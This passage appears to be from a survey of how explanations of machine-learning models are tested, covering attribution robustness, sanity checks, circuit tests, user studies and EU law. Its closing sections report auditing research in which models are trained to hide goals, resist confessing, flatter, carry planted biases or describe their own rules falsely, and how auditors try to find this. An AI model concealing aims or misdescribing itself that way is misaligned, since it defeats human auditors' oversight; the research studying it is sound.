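*Explanation method robustness* requires a method to agree with itself. Let z₁ and z₂ be two cases, each consisting of an input and the model's output for it. X(z) is the method's explanation of a case, d′ measures the distance between cases, and d measures the distance between explanations. Then

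d′(z₁, z₂) < ε ⇒ d( X(z₁), X(z₂) ) < δ

d′(z₁, z₂) > ε′ ⇒ d( X(z₁), X(z₂) ) > δ′

Similar cases should get similar explanations, and very different cases should get different ones. Researchers choose the four tolerances to suit the context. A parallel pair of conditions applies to explanations of whole models.

*Explanatory robustness* requires different methods with the same goal to agree with each other. If X̂ is a second method, and φ translates its output into the format of the first, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap, then

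d( X(z₁), φ(X̂(z₁)) ) < η

d′(z₁, z₂) > γ ⇒ d( X(z₁), φ(X̂(z₂)) ) > η′

So the two methods should agree about the same case, but one method's explanation of a case should not match the other's explanation of a very different case.

Schuster and Boge insist on testing each method by itself first, because unreliable methods can agree by accident. For example, two methods that trace the outlines of the objects in a photograph will agree about every photograph, although neither method's output depends on the model. Testing each method separately on two very different models would reveal the problem, because its output would be the same for both. If only one method is unreliable, comparing the two methods shows that something is wrong but not which one to discard.

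Existing methods often fail this test. In one study that Schuster and Boge cite, adding a constant to the input data changed several kinds of saliency map, although the network's predictions stayed the same. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, has shown that saliency maps can also be nearly identical for two completely different predictions.

However, a correct explanation can also violate the condition that very different cases get different explanations. Suppose a credit score equals income plus twice savings. The gradient is then 1 for income and 2 for savings for every applicant, so a rich applicant and a poor one get the same correct explanation. Schuster and Boge allow exceptions where different cases should share an explanation, but a researcher must already know something about the correct explanation to know where the exceptions belong.

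Methods that share a source of error can also agree on a wrong explanation. With a black image as the baseline, for example, SHAP and Integrated Gradients agree perfectly about black pixels, but both miss a model's reliance on the blackness of tyres. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. After such training, agreement is much weaker evidence that the explanations are correct. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that nobody has yet established how closely meeting their criteria correlates with giving correct explanations.

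### How much attribution methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four datasets and eight models, and found that they often disagreed. In interviews, 84 per cent of participants said they had encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and the researchers found no principled approach that people used to resolve them. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation between methods that people treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means that two methods rank the input features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

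These figures are a good reason not to swap one method for another, but they don't show that either is wrong. Sarpong and Commey point out that plain gradients and SHAP measure different things, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. In the earlier example of two lending models, income had a score of 0.2 in both, but near the applicant's income, one model's prediction fell as income rose. For that model, a positive score and a negative gradient would both be correct.

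Sarpong and Commey therefore recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features, then comparing their other settings. If one method with fixed settings ranks the features differently each time it runs, differences in setup can't explain the disagreement, so the fault lies in the method. This gives Schuster and Boge another reason to start with self-consistency.

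### Scrambling the weights

If a heatmap shows what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is removed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks based on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter check, researchers replace a trained network's weights with random ones and compare the maps. In the data check, they train a copy of the network on shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 0 may be labeled 7, and compare its maps with the original ones. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses neither the model nor its training data, produces pictures that look much like saliency maps.

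*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. Plain gradients changed a great deal as researchers randomized the weights. But when they multiplied each gradient by the pixel's value, the outline of a bird stayed visible throughout, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). A pixel with a value near zero will usually get a score near zero whatever the weights are, so the photograph remains visible in the explanation. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive values back through the network, among the methods that do not depend on the weights at all.

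*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed this verdict by showing that the result depends on the images used. If a picture contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object, so similar maps are not a flaw in the method. The researchers built images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these images, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network.

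Developers still use the parameter check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applied it to a new image classifier by scrambling the layers one after another, starting with the deepest, and the maps changed considerably. Passing shows only that a map depends on the weights, so a method that converted the weights into a meaningless pattern would also pass.

### Dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis had made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) collects similar results from AI, where researchers have found plausible explanations in networks with random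 weights. For instance, sparse autoencoders have recovered apparently interpretable features from untrained language models.

They propose a test that works for almost any method. Researchers apply the method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, and score each explanation in the same way. They then calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

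If 4 of 100 random networks do at least as well as the trained one, p is 5/101, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Even 20 random networks can be enough, since p is 1/21, or 0.048, if none does as well.

Méloux and colleagues tried this on *probes*, simple classifiers that predict some property of a text from a network's activations. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model, and of 100 random copies. On every layer of the trained model, the probes did far better than guessing but not significantly better than they did on the random copies.

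This is probably because even a random network turns different words into different activations. The probe itself can then learn which activations go with words such as "awful". So a successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to judge a review, but not that BERT learned to judge reviews during training.

In two further experiments, training made a difference, but a smaller one than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Probes for parts of speech did better on trained BERT than on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other experiment probed a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters for the latitude and longitude of places. The numbers that represent each word before the first layer accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent after the last layer. Trained layers did slightly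 better than random ones, and clearly better by the end.

Besides scrambling the whole network, researchers can scramble a single part to see whether it matters, or compare the trained network with an earlier stage of its own training. But beating random networks doesn't make an explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues give the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only one of these nodes reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with both. To tell them apart, a researcher can set the node missing from the smaller circuit to 1 while the input is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the smaller circuit predicts 0.

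### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two of the circuits were compiled into their networks from known programs, so there was good reason to expect them to pass. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained language models.

Three of the tests set a strict standard. For *equivalence*, the circuit should outscore the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40 and 60 per cent). For *independence*, the scores of the network without the circuit should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores. For *minimality*, every connection in the circuit should matter. Shi and colleagues measured this by adding random paths to the circuit and then removing connections from those paths. Removing a real connection should change the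 score more than at least 90 per cent of these random removals do.

| Circuit | Task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two compiled circuits | Reverse a sequence; calculate the proportion of x's in it | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Complete a repeated pattern, such as "Dursley" after "Durs" | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Name the next variable in the description of a Python function | Fail | Fail | Pass |
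| Names | Name the person who receives something | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The names and greater-than circuits come from GPT-2 small, while the induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller toy models. By these stricter tests, the names circuit, which Wang and colleagues had tested in other ways, leaves out something useful and contains something superfluous. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of its connections, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

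A circuit passes each of these tests if the test finds no evidence against it, so a bad circuit could pass when there is too little data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would miss a real fault. The standard may also be too strict, since a circuit that gives a useful explanation could fail for being slightly but consistently worse than the full model.

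Shi and colleagues therefore also compared each discovered circuit with 100 random circuits from the same network. The names and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits with 90 per cent of the network's connections. The induction and docstring circuits did better than random circuits with 30 per cent. These results show that the published circuits are far from arbitrary, but they are less impressive than they sound. If a task needs 50 particular connections, and a random circuit includes each with a probability of 0.9, it will include all 50 only about once in 200 tries.

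Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random connections from outside it. But when the random connections could come from anywhere in the network, the docstring circuit failed this test. For both GPT-2 circuits, removing every connection in the network sometimes did less damage than removing the circuit alone. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the missing values with values from an altered prompt, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

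According to Méloux and colleagues, circuits often fail to generalise to new inputs, and minor experimental choices can change which circuit a method finds. They regard the tests of Shi and colleagues as the closest existing practice to what they recommend. But comparing a circuit with random circuits does not account for the search that found it. If a researcher tries thousands of circuits and keeps the best, it will probably beat 100 random ones even if the network has learned nothing. To find out how good a circuit the search would find in such a network, she has to run the same search on networks with random weights.

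### Which tests suit which explanations

Tests of attribution mostly check outputs, whereas tests of mechanisms can also check the steps in between.

| Test | What it applies to | What passing shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change the input and rerun the model | Predictions that people draw from attribution scores; counterfactual explanations | The prediction holds for the changes tried |
| Compare one method's explanations of similar and different cases | Mainly attribution | The method is stable and responds to differences |
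| Compare methods | Attribution methods that measure the same quantity | The result is not peculiar to one method |
| Scramble the weights | Attribution, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits | The result depends on the weights or, if the trained network scores better, on what it learned |
| Compare with random circuits | Circuits | The choice of connections is better than chance |
| Equivalence, independence and minimality | Circuits | The test found no missing or superfluous parts on the prompts used |
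| Intervene on internal variables | Mechanisms | The steps tested have the effects that the explanation predicts |

The right test depends on the claim. If a cardiologist says only that a heatmap reflects what a model has learned about electrocardiograms, scrambling the model's weights and checking whether the heatmap changes is a fair test. If she says that the model relies on the height of the T-wave, she needs to change the height and rerun the model. If she says that a particular group of nodes measures the height and passes it on, she also has to intervene on those nodes, and check that the search that found them doesn't find an equally convincing group in a network that wasn't trained on electrocardiograms.

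## What explanations do for users

An explanation could pass all of these tests and still be useless to the person who receives it. Finding out whether it is useful requires experiments with people, and XAI researchers run few of them. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) cites a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, only 21 per cent of which tested the explanations on users.

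### Four things to measure

Researchers could test whether a loan officer can predict the outputs of the lending model she uses, which is called *forward simulation*. They could count how many of her lending decisions turn out to be right. They could check whether she follows the model when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Or they could ask her whether she feels she understands the model.

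An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving another. Suppose the model is right about 80 of 100 applicants, and the officer follows it 70 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She makes 62 correct decisions, 56 by following the model and 6 by overruling it. If explanations persuade her to follow it 90 per cent of the time, the total rises to 74, but she catches only 2 of the model's 20 mistakes instead of 6. Her decisions have improved, although she is no better at telling when the model is wrong. If the model were right less than half the time, the same persuasion would make her decisions worse.

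Warren and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, an earlier experiment with a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin. Participants who saw rules contrasting the app's advice with an alternative reported understanding the app better than those who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

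### Does a more correct explanation help more?

The XAI methods that score best on correctness tests are useful only if people do better with more correct explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, using explanations whose correctness they could set exactly.

Each generated curve wandered at random over 200 points, with a peak or a valley 30 points wide added somewhere along it. A simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and curves with an added valley in class B, and a heatmap highlighted the stretch that determined the class. Random wandering produces peaks and valleys of much the same size, so people could hardly find the added one without the heatmap. The heatmap showed them where to look but not which class the curve belonged to, so it did not give the answer away.

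Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and randomly divided them into four groups. One group saw correct heatmaps. For the other three, the researchers shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that it overlapped the correct one by 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Everyone predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback, then of 20 more without it. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

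| Overlap with the true stretch | People | Correct predictions | Difference from full overlap, in points (95% confidence interval) | People who described the rule correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

The two larger differences are substantial, at 0.76 and 0.87 standard deviations. The result for 85 per cent is inconclusive. Accuracy was hardly lower in the 55 per cent group than in the 70 per cent group, and Baer and colleagues take this as a sign of a threshold below which further errors in the explanation stop mattering. This isn't very convincing, because the 70 per cent group was already within five points of guessing, so accuracy could not fall much further. A steady decline to the level of guessing would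 look much the same.

Even a fully correct explanation did little for many people. In the first group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent of their predictions right, while many of the others scored close to chance. Nobody in the two worst groups got more than 75 per cent right. Of the 23 good predictors, twelve described the AI's rule correctly, nine described a wrong pattern and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned the rule without being able to put it into words, since the shape of a curve is hard to describe.

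People's sense of understanding was a poor guide to how well they predicted. In the group with correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the two worst groups, 40 and 37 per cent agreed, although these groups did little better than guessing. Self-ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were correct, but the correlations were mostly near zero when the heatmaps were not. Users can rarely check whether an explanation is correct, so they usually cannot tell whether their feeling of understanding is reliable.

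The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot show whether a misplaced heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the curves. With a real model, a heatmap can be correct about the model but wrong about the data. For the labelled apple that CLIP misclassified, a correct heatmap would highlight the label, and the experiment doesn't show whether users would then notice the mistake or just conclude that labels matter.

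### Adding up the bars

*CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) studied how people reason with the scores that SHAP and LIME produce. The models in the study sorted wines by quality, people by income and land by type of forest, each using five input features. Some participants saw *attribution* charts, with blue bars for features that pushed the output towards one label and red bars for those that pushed it towards the other. Others saw *importance*, a simpler chart of how strongly features supported the model's output, which left out any that counted against it.

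Twenty students first thought aloud while predicting the models' outputs. With attribution, they all weighed the blue bars against the red ones. With importance, they used several strategies. Some looked at the features with the longest bars and tried to remember earlier cases with similar values. Others worked out from experience which way each feature pushed the output, then added up the bars. A few looked for patterns in the bars alone, such as vinegar taint mattering more than alcohol, and ignored the wine's values. Ignoring the values is a mistake because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some participants got confused and gave up on the explanation.

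In the main experiment, 335 people recruited online each completed two sessions. Each session had 10 training cases with feedback, 18 test cases with the explanation on screen and 18 without it. A control group saw no explanations. Another 165 people failed a comprehension test and did not take part, so the results apply only to people who could read the charts. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which participants correctly predicted the model's output.

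| Task | Never saw explanations | Importance on screen | Attribution on screen | Trained with importance, tested without | Trained with attribution, tested without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 68 | 80 | 86 | 74 | 80 |
| Forest type | 58 | 62 | 95 | 59 | 57 |
| Wine quality | 61 | 65 | 84 | 69 | 67 |

People who saw attribution beat the control group by 17 to 37 percentage points, a statistically significant difference in all three tasks. Those who saw importance beat it by 4 to 12 points, which was significant only for income.

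The large gains from attribution are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. Shapley values add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline, so anyone who adds up the signed bars has more or less calculated the output. A participant can do this without any idea of what alcohol or sulphates have to do with the quality of wine. (The heatmaps in Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by not revealing the class.)

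The results after the bars disappeared are more informative. Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that people who had trained with explanations then significantly outperformed the control group, which would mean they had learned something lasting. But their significance tests support this in only one of six comparisons, for people who had trained with importance on the wine task. On forest types, people who had trained with attribution dropped from 95 per cent to 57, one point below people who had never seen an explanation.

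To find out how people had reasoned, Bin Rawshan and colleagues fitted simulations of memory and attention to each participant's answers. By this estimate, people ignored the importance scores in 22 to 35 per cent of sessions even when the scores were on screen. When attribution was no longer on screen, 32 to 65 per cent still tried to weigh each feature's influence from memory. The rest fell back on a few features that seemed to matter, as the control group did. These are inferences from a fitted model, but they agree with what the students said aloud.

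People also draw conclusions from scores that the scores don't support. In a study of loan-style decisions, *Explanation Navigator* (2026) found that people used a feature's score to infer the effect of changing that feature, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues had proved unreliable. Participants usually ranked the features correctly, but four of them also used the sign and size of a score to infer which way the feature should change. Participants drew unsupported conclusions from other kinds of explanation too. Four inferred a feature's general effect from a single counterfactual. When participants saw curves of how the output changes with one feature, all of them tried to work out which features mattered most. They seem to have filled the gaps in each explanation with their own assumptions.

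One remedy would be to describe the whole model to people instead of giving them scores for one case. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared two such descriptions in an experiment with 340 people. One was a set of fixed weights to multiply each feature by, and the other was a decision tree, a series of questions such as whether alcohol is above a certain level. The weights helped most with a model of wine quality, in which the features had roughly linear effects. The tree helped most with a model that separated edible from poisonous mushrooms, in which the effects were not linear. People found the tree harder to use from memory than when they could read it.

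So neither form of explanation was better in general, and people may have done best with whichever one described the model more accurately. In the same experiment, they were worse at choosing a change that would alter the output than at predicting the output. This matters for Woodward's account, under which a good explanation should help people identify such changes.

### "Because" and "if"

Warren and colleagues compared causal with counterfactual explanations. They invented an app, SafeLimit, that classifies a person as over or under the legal alcohol limit for driving based on their weight, sex, number of drinks, drinking time and whether they have eaten. They divided 127 people into three groups. The control group read only the app's result, for example that John was over the limit. The causal group read that he was over the limit because he drank 4 units of alcohol. The counterfactual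 group read that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Everyone judged 40 cases with feedback and their group's explanation, if any, then 40 new cases with neither.

Over both halves, the counterfactual group was right in 63.6 per cent of cases, the causal group in 61.4 per cent and the control group, which saw no explanations, in 59.0 per cent. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was statistically significant. The counterfactual group's lead was no larger in the second half than in the first, so there is no sign that its explanations helped people learn faster.

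People who read counterfactual explanations rated their satisfaction with them 0.76 standard deviations higher than people who read causal ones, and their trust in the app 0.88 standard deviations higher, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. A company that chose between these explanations by asking its customers would pick the counterfactuals, even though the customers might understand its system no better.

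This is not evidence against causal explanation as philosophers define it. "Because he drank 4 units" names one input feature but leaves out how it combines with the others and what the result would have been with a different number. The counterfactual comes closer to Woodward's standard because it describes a change and its result. Warren and colleagues note that general causal rules, which they did not test, had done better in some earlier studies.

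Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, ran four further experiments with a version of SafeLimit. They made the two kinds of explanation more alike. For example, a counterfactual explanation might be that Zoe would have been over the limit if she had drunk more, and the matching causal explanation would be that she was under it because she drank little. Half of the participants instead used ChemSafe, a made-up app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. It used the same cases and logic, but with unfamiliar labels such as "occupational exposure limit".

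In the first experiment, 177 people rated 16 explanations and then predicted the app's verdict on 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but both led to equally accurate predictions. In the second, 173 people saw the same explanations but then decided for themselves whether to drive or handle the chemical. People who had read counterfactuals agreed with the app more often, but the effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation. Counterfactuals did better when the right answer was "safe", and causal explanations did better when it was "unsafe".

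Celar and Byrne suggest that people respond to whichever explanation mentions the bad outcome. Only the counterfactual mentions being over the limit when someone is under it, and only the causal explanation does when someone is over it. This fits the results well, but it means the advantage may have little to do with counterfactuals as such, and a plain warning might have worked equally well.

In the last two experiments, Celar and Byrne reversed every verdict and explanation, so that drinking *less* supposedly put people over the limit. After seeing 16 such cases, people asked to predict the app's next verdicts matched them only 42 per cent of the time for alcohol, compared with 52 per cent for chemicals. Results were almost the same when people made their own decisions. The form of explanation made no difference to predictions or decisions.

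A score of 42 per cent is worse than guessing. These participants had seen an app that was consistently wrong and still expected it to be sensible, presumably because they relied on what they already knew about alcohol. People in the first experiment probably did the same, since they were right 66 per cent of the time about drinking but only 56 per cent about chemicals, although the numbers behind the cases were the same. Forward simulation can therefore make an explanation look more successful than it was if people know the subject, which is why Baer and colleagues used meaningless curves. Prior knowledge also protects people from bad advice. Participants rated the reversed explanations as much less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, where they had no way of noticing that anything was wrong.

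### More recent comparisons

Newer studies have done little to strengthen the case for counterfactuals. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested them on a model that estimates house prices. Participants saw no explanation, feature importance, an ordinary counterfactual, or a counterfactual that gave an interval instead of a single value. They then estimated the true price and the model's prediction, and chose whether to make an estimate themselves or leave it to the model. The study did not confirm the benefits that earlier work had found for ordinary counterfactuals.

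*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) is one of the few papers to examine reliance separately. When the AI was right, people who saw counterfactuals relied on it more and found the task less demanding. This reliance is desirable, but the finding comes from a post hoc analysis, which also suggests that accuracy may sometimes have fallen in the same cases. Feature-based explanations may not have improved accuracy compared with other kinds of AI assistance. Some participants also found counterfactuals harder to understand. This is compatible with the results of Warren and colleagues, who found counterfactuals more satisfying than short causal explanations but not significantly more satisfying than a bare verdict. How much people like counterfactuals may depend on what they are compared with.

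Even someone who understands a counterfactual may have little use for it, because the distance formula behind it may not reflect what she finds easy to change. For example, she may find it harder to save another 5,000 than to earn another 10,000. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 20 online workers which counterfactuals they preferred, and the workers' choices agreed with the formula in only 64 per cent of cases. Sometimes nothing relevant can change. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), which compares causal and counterfactual explanations in automated homes and offices, notes that the two then differ only in wording.

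A fairer test of scientific explanation would give people a causal model with several variables and the links between them. *CausalXRL* (2026) did this for an AI system that plays a game. One group saw a causal model of each situation, the other saw SHAP scores, and both had to predict what the system would do. But only the SHAP group could look back at earlier situations, so a difference between the groups might reflect this extra information rather than the explanations.

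None of these experiments gave people a mechanistic explanation of a network, such as a circuit, or tested Tuckey and colleagues' assumption that lay users do better with scientific explanations than with AI-specific ones. On this evidence, the case for giving users mechanistic explanations is supported only by argument. The results for simpler explanations are not encouraging. Many people struggled with one correctly highlighted stretch of a curve, and the names circuit in GPT-2 small is more complex than that, with 26 attention heads.

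But users may not need to see the mechanism to benefit from its discovery. Researchers who had found the neurons behind CLIP's mistake could warn people that written labels can mislead it. An experiment could give one group of users this warning, another a heatmap, and a third the full account of the neurons, then compare how many of CLIP's mistakes each group caught. If the warning worked as well as the full account, mechanistic research would still have helped users, but only because someone had put the findings in plain terms.

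### What people can claim in law

Some people receive explanations because the law entitles them to them. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a person subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed the customer's credit as inadequate.

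The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles *actually* applied to the personal data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but a court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. If a company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

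This nearly requires an explanation to be both true of the system and usable by the person who receives it. A lender could not comply by handing over the network's weights, though Erasmus and colleagues would count them as an explanation. A counterfactual seems the easiest way to comply, and anyone who can run the model can check it. The experiments give less reason to expect customers to understand the system after reading one.

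Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation from organisations that use certain high-risk systems, for instance to assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions based on the system's output that have legal or similarly significant effects, if the person affected considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A later amendment postponed the main duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and it is uncertain how much anyone can claim under Article 86 before then.

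Explaining a system's role differs from explaining its output. If a bank's staff approve every applicant whom a model scores above 70 and review the rest by hand, a rejected applicant needs to know about the review as well as the score. Attribution methods, counterfactuals and circuits can't describe that review, because it is something the staff did with the model's output.

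## What explanations do for auditors

An auditor asks what a model might do in future, whereas a rejected customer asks about a decision that a company has already made. In particular, the auditor tries to find or rule out behaviours that ordinary use doesn't reveal. For example, a model might give frank feedback to almost everybody but only praise to one company's staff. The auditor can use *black-box tools*, which need only the model's inputs and outputs, or *white-box tools*, which also read or change its internals. Circuits and other mechanistic explanations depend on white-box tools, so auditors should gain most from these explanations.

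It is hard to test whether explanations help auditors, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's hidden behaviours. Researchers get round this with *auditing games*, in which they train a model to have a particular behaviour, then see whether investigators who don't know what it is can find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues held the first large game in 2025, with four human teams. They trained a model to please its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training, and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams detected the aim. The tools included sparse autoencoders, which split activations into internal features, and a method of making the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) attributes the success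 to inspecting the active internal features.

People can uncover a model's hidden aim, and sparse autoencoders can help them. But Marks and colleagues used one model and several tools, and nobody could repeat the auditing game after learning the answer, so the game could not measure how much each tool contributed.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues made the game repeatable by replacing the people with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in a language model with 70 billion parameters, including flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting fake solutions to impossible programming problems as real. They planted each behaviour using either documents that describe it or sample conversations that display it, and they taught the model not to confess in one of two ways. Combining these methods produced four versions for each behaviour,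 56 models in all.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Three black-box methods did no better by themselves: writing the start of the audited model's answer, having the model continue a text outside any conversation, and having it write the user's next message. When a second language model wrote many varied prompts for these methods and gave the auditor all the results, success rose to 58.0 per cent for continuing a text, 53.2 per cent for writing the user's message and 51.6 per cent for starting the answer.

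None of the five white-box tools did as well overall. One was a sparse autoencoder. Another, the *logit lens*, converts activations partway through a network into the words they would produce if processing stopped there. A third, the *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The last two used *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to the activations, for example to push the model towards honesty.

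How much these tools helped depended on the target's training. With the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for models trained on documents. For models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34 per cent with or without the tools. With the stronger training against confessing, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and 3.8 points for models trained on conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

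One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when a conversation turned to specific laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and criticism of government, questioned the model about policy, and found the bias in 8 runs. This is the kind of help that advocates of white-box tools hope for, but the agent found the bias in 15 runs with each of two black-box tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the agent had the model write users' messages, however, many of the invented users claimed to work for Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

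The agent caused some of the failures. On one model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3 per cent, because steered models often confessed to faults they did not have and the agent pursued them. A more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, might make better use of the same evidence.

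AuditBench tests whether auditors can find a behaviour, but not whether they can rule one out. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and one right guess in ten counts as success, so false alarms are not penalised. Even if a method never raised a false alarm, finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some hidden behaviour, and her method would find it 47 per cent of the time. If she finds nothing, the chance that it is there falls only to (0.1 × 0.53) / (0.1 × 0.53 + 0.9), or 5.6 per cent. If her method's success rate were 22.2 per cent, the average in AuditBench's hardest group, the chance would fall only to 8 per cent.

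### Equal behaviour, unequal difficulty

A behaviour might be easy to find just because the model displays it often. Szablewski and colleagues controlled for this when they planted three harmless quirks in small language models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the military came up. They used seven training methods and adjusted each until the versions of a quirk appeared about equally often.

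White-box tools still found the quirk far more easily in some versions than in others, and which versions were easiest varied by quirk. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in these models, but only 16.3 per cent in models that had learned the same quirks from these models' answers. Even a new set of training data for the submarine quirk changed how easy it was to find. Comparing a model with an earlier version that lacked the quirk generally gave the best results, but auditors of a real model often have no such version.

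These models have only about a billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. But Szablewski and colleagues make a good case that success on models trained one way poorly predicts success on models trained another way. A developer doesn't know which kind of planted behaviour, if any, resembles the faults of its own model.

### When a model misdescribes itself

A white-box tool can also look useful when the auditor could have learned the same thing by asking the model. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed a benchmark to separate the benefit of such tools from what auditors can learn by asking. They trained 720 copies of a two-billion-parameter model to answer yes or no to descriptions with ten labelled fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed its own hidden rule, a decision tree that used one to four of the fields.

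A third of the copies learned to explain their answers by the true rule, and a third had no training in explanation. The rest learned to cite a false rule that used entirely different fields. For example, a model whose answers depended on whether logging was on might attribute them to whether the user had access to tools.

For each copy, the investigator saw ten inputs with the model's answers. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule that seemed to fit them, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 more inputs. Each method added one piece of evidence about the same ten inputs, and the baseline added none.

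Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what a white-box tool can add. Let D be the ten inputs and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc\* is the best accuracy anyone could achieve on new inputs with the evidence in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc\*(D, V, W) − Acc\*(D, V) ≤ √( ½ I(Y; W | D, V, X) )

where I is the information W provides about Y beyond what D, V and X already provide. If I is 0.005, measured with natural logarithms, the tool can add at most √0.0025 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. If the model's explanation already gives the whole rule, I is zero and the tool can add nothing.

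The table gives the percentage of new answers that each method predicted correctly.

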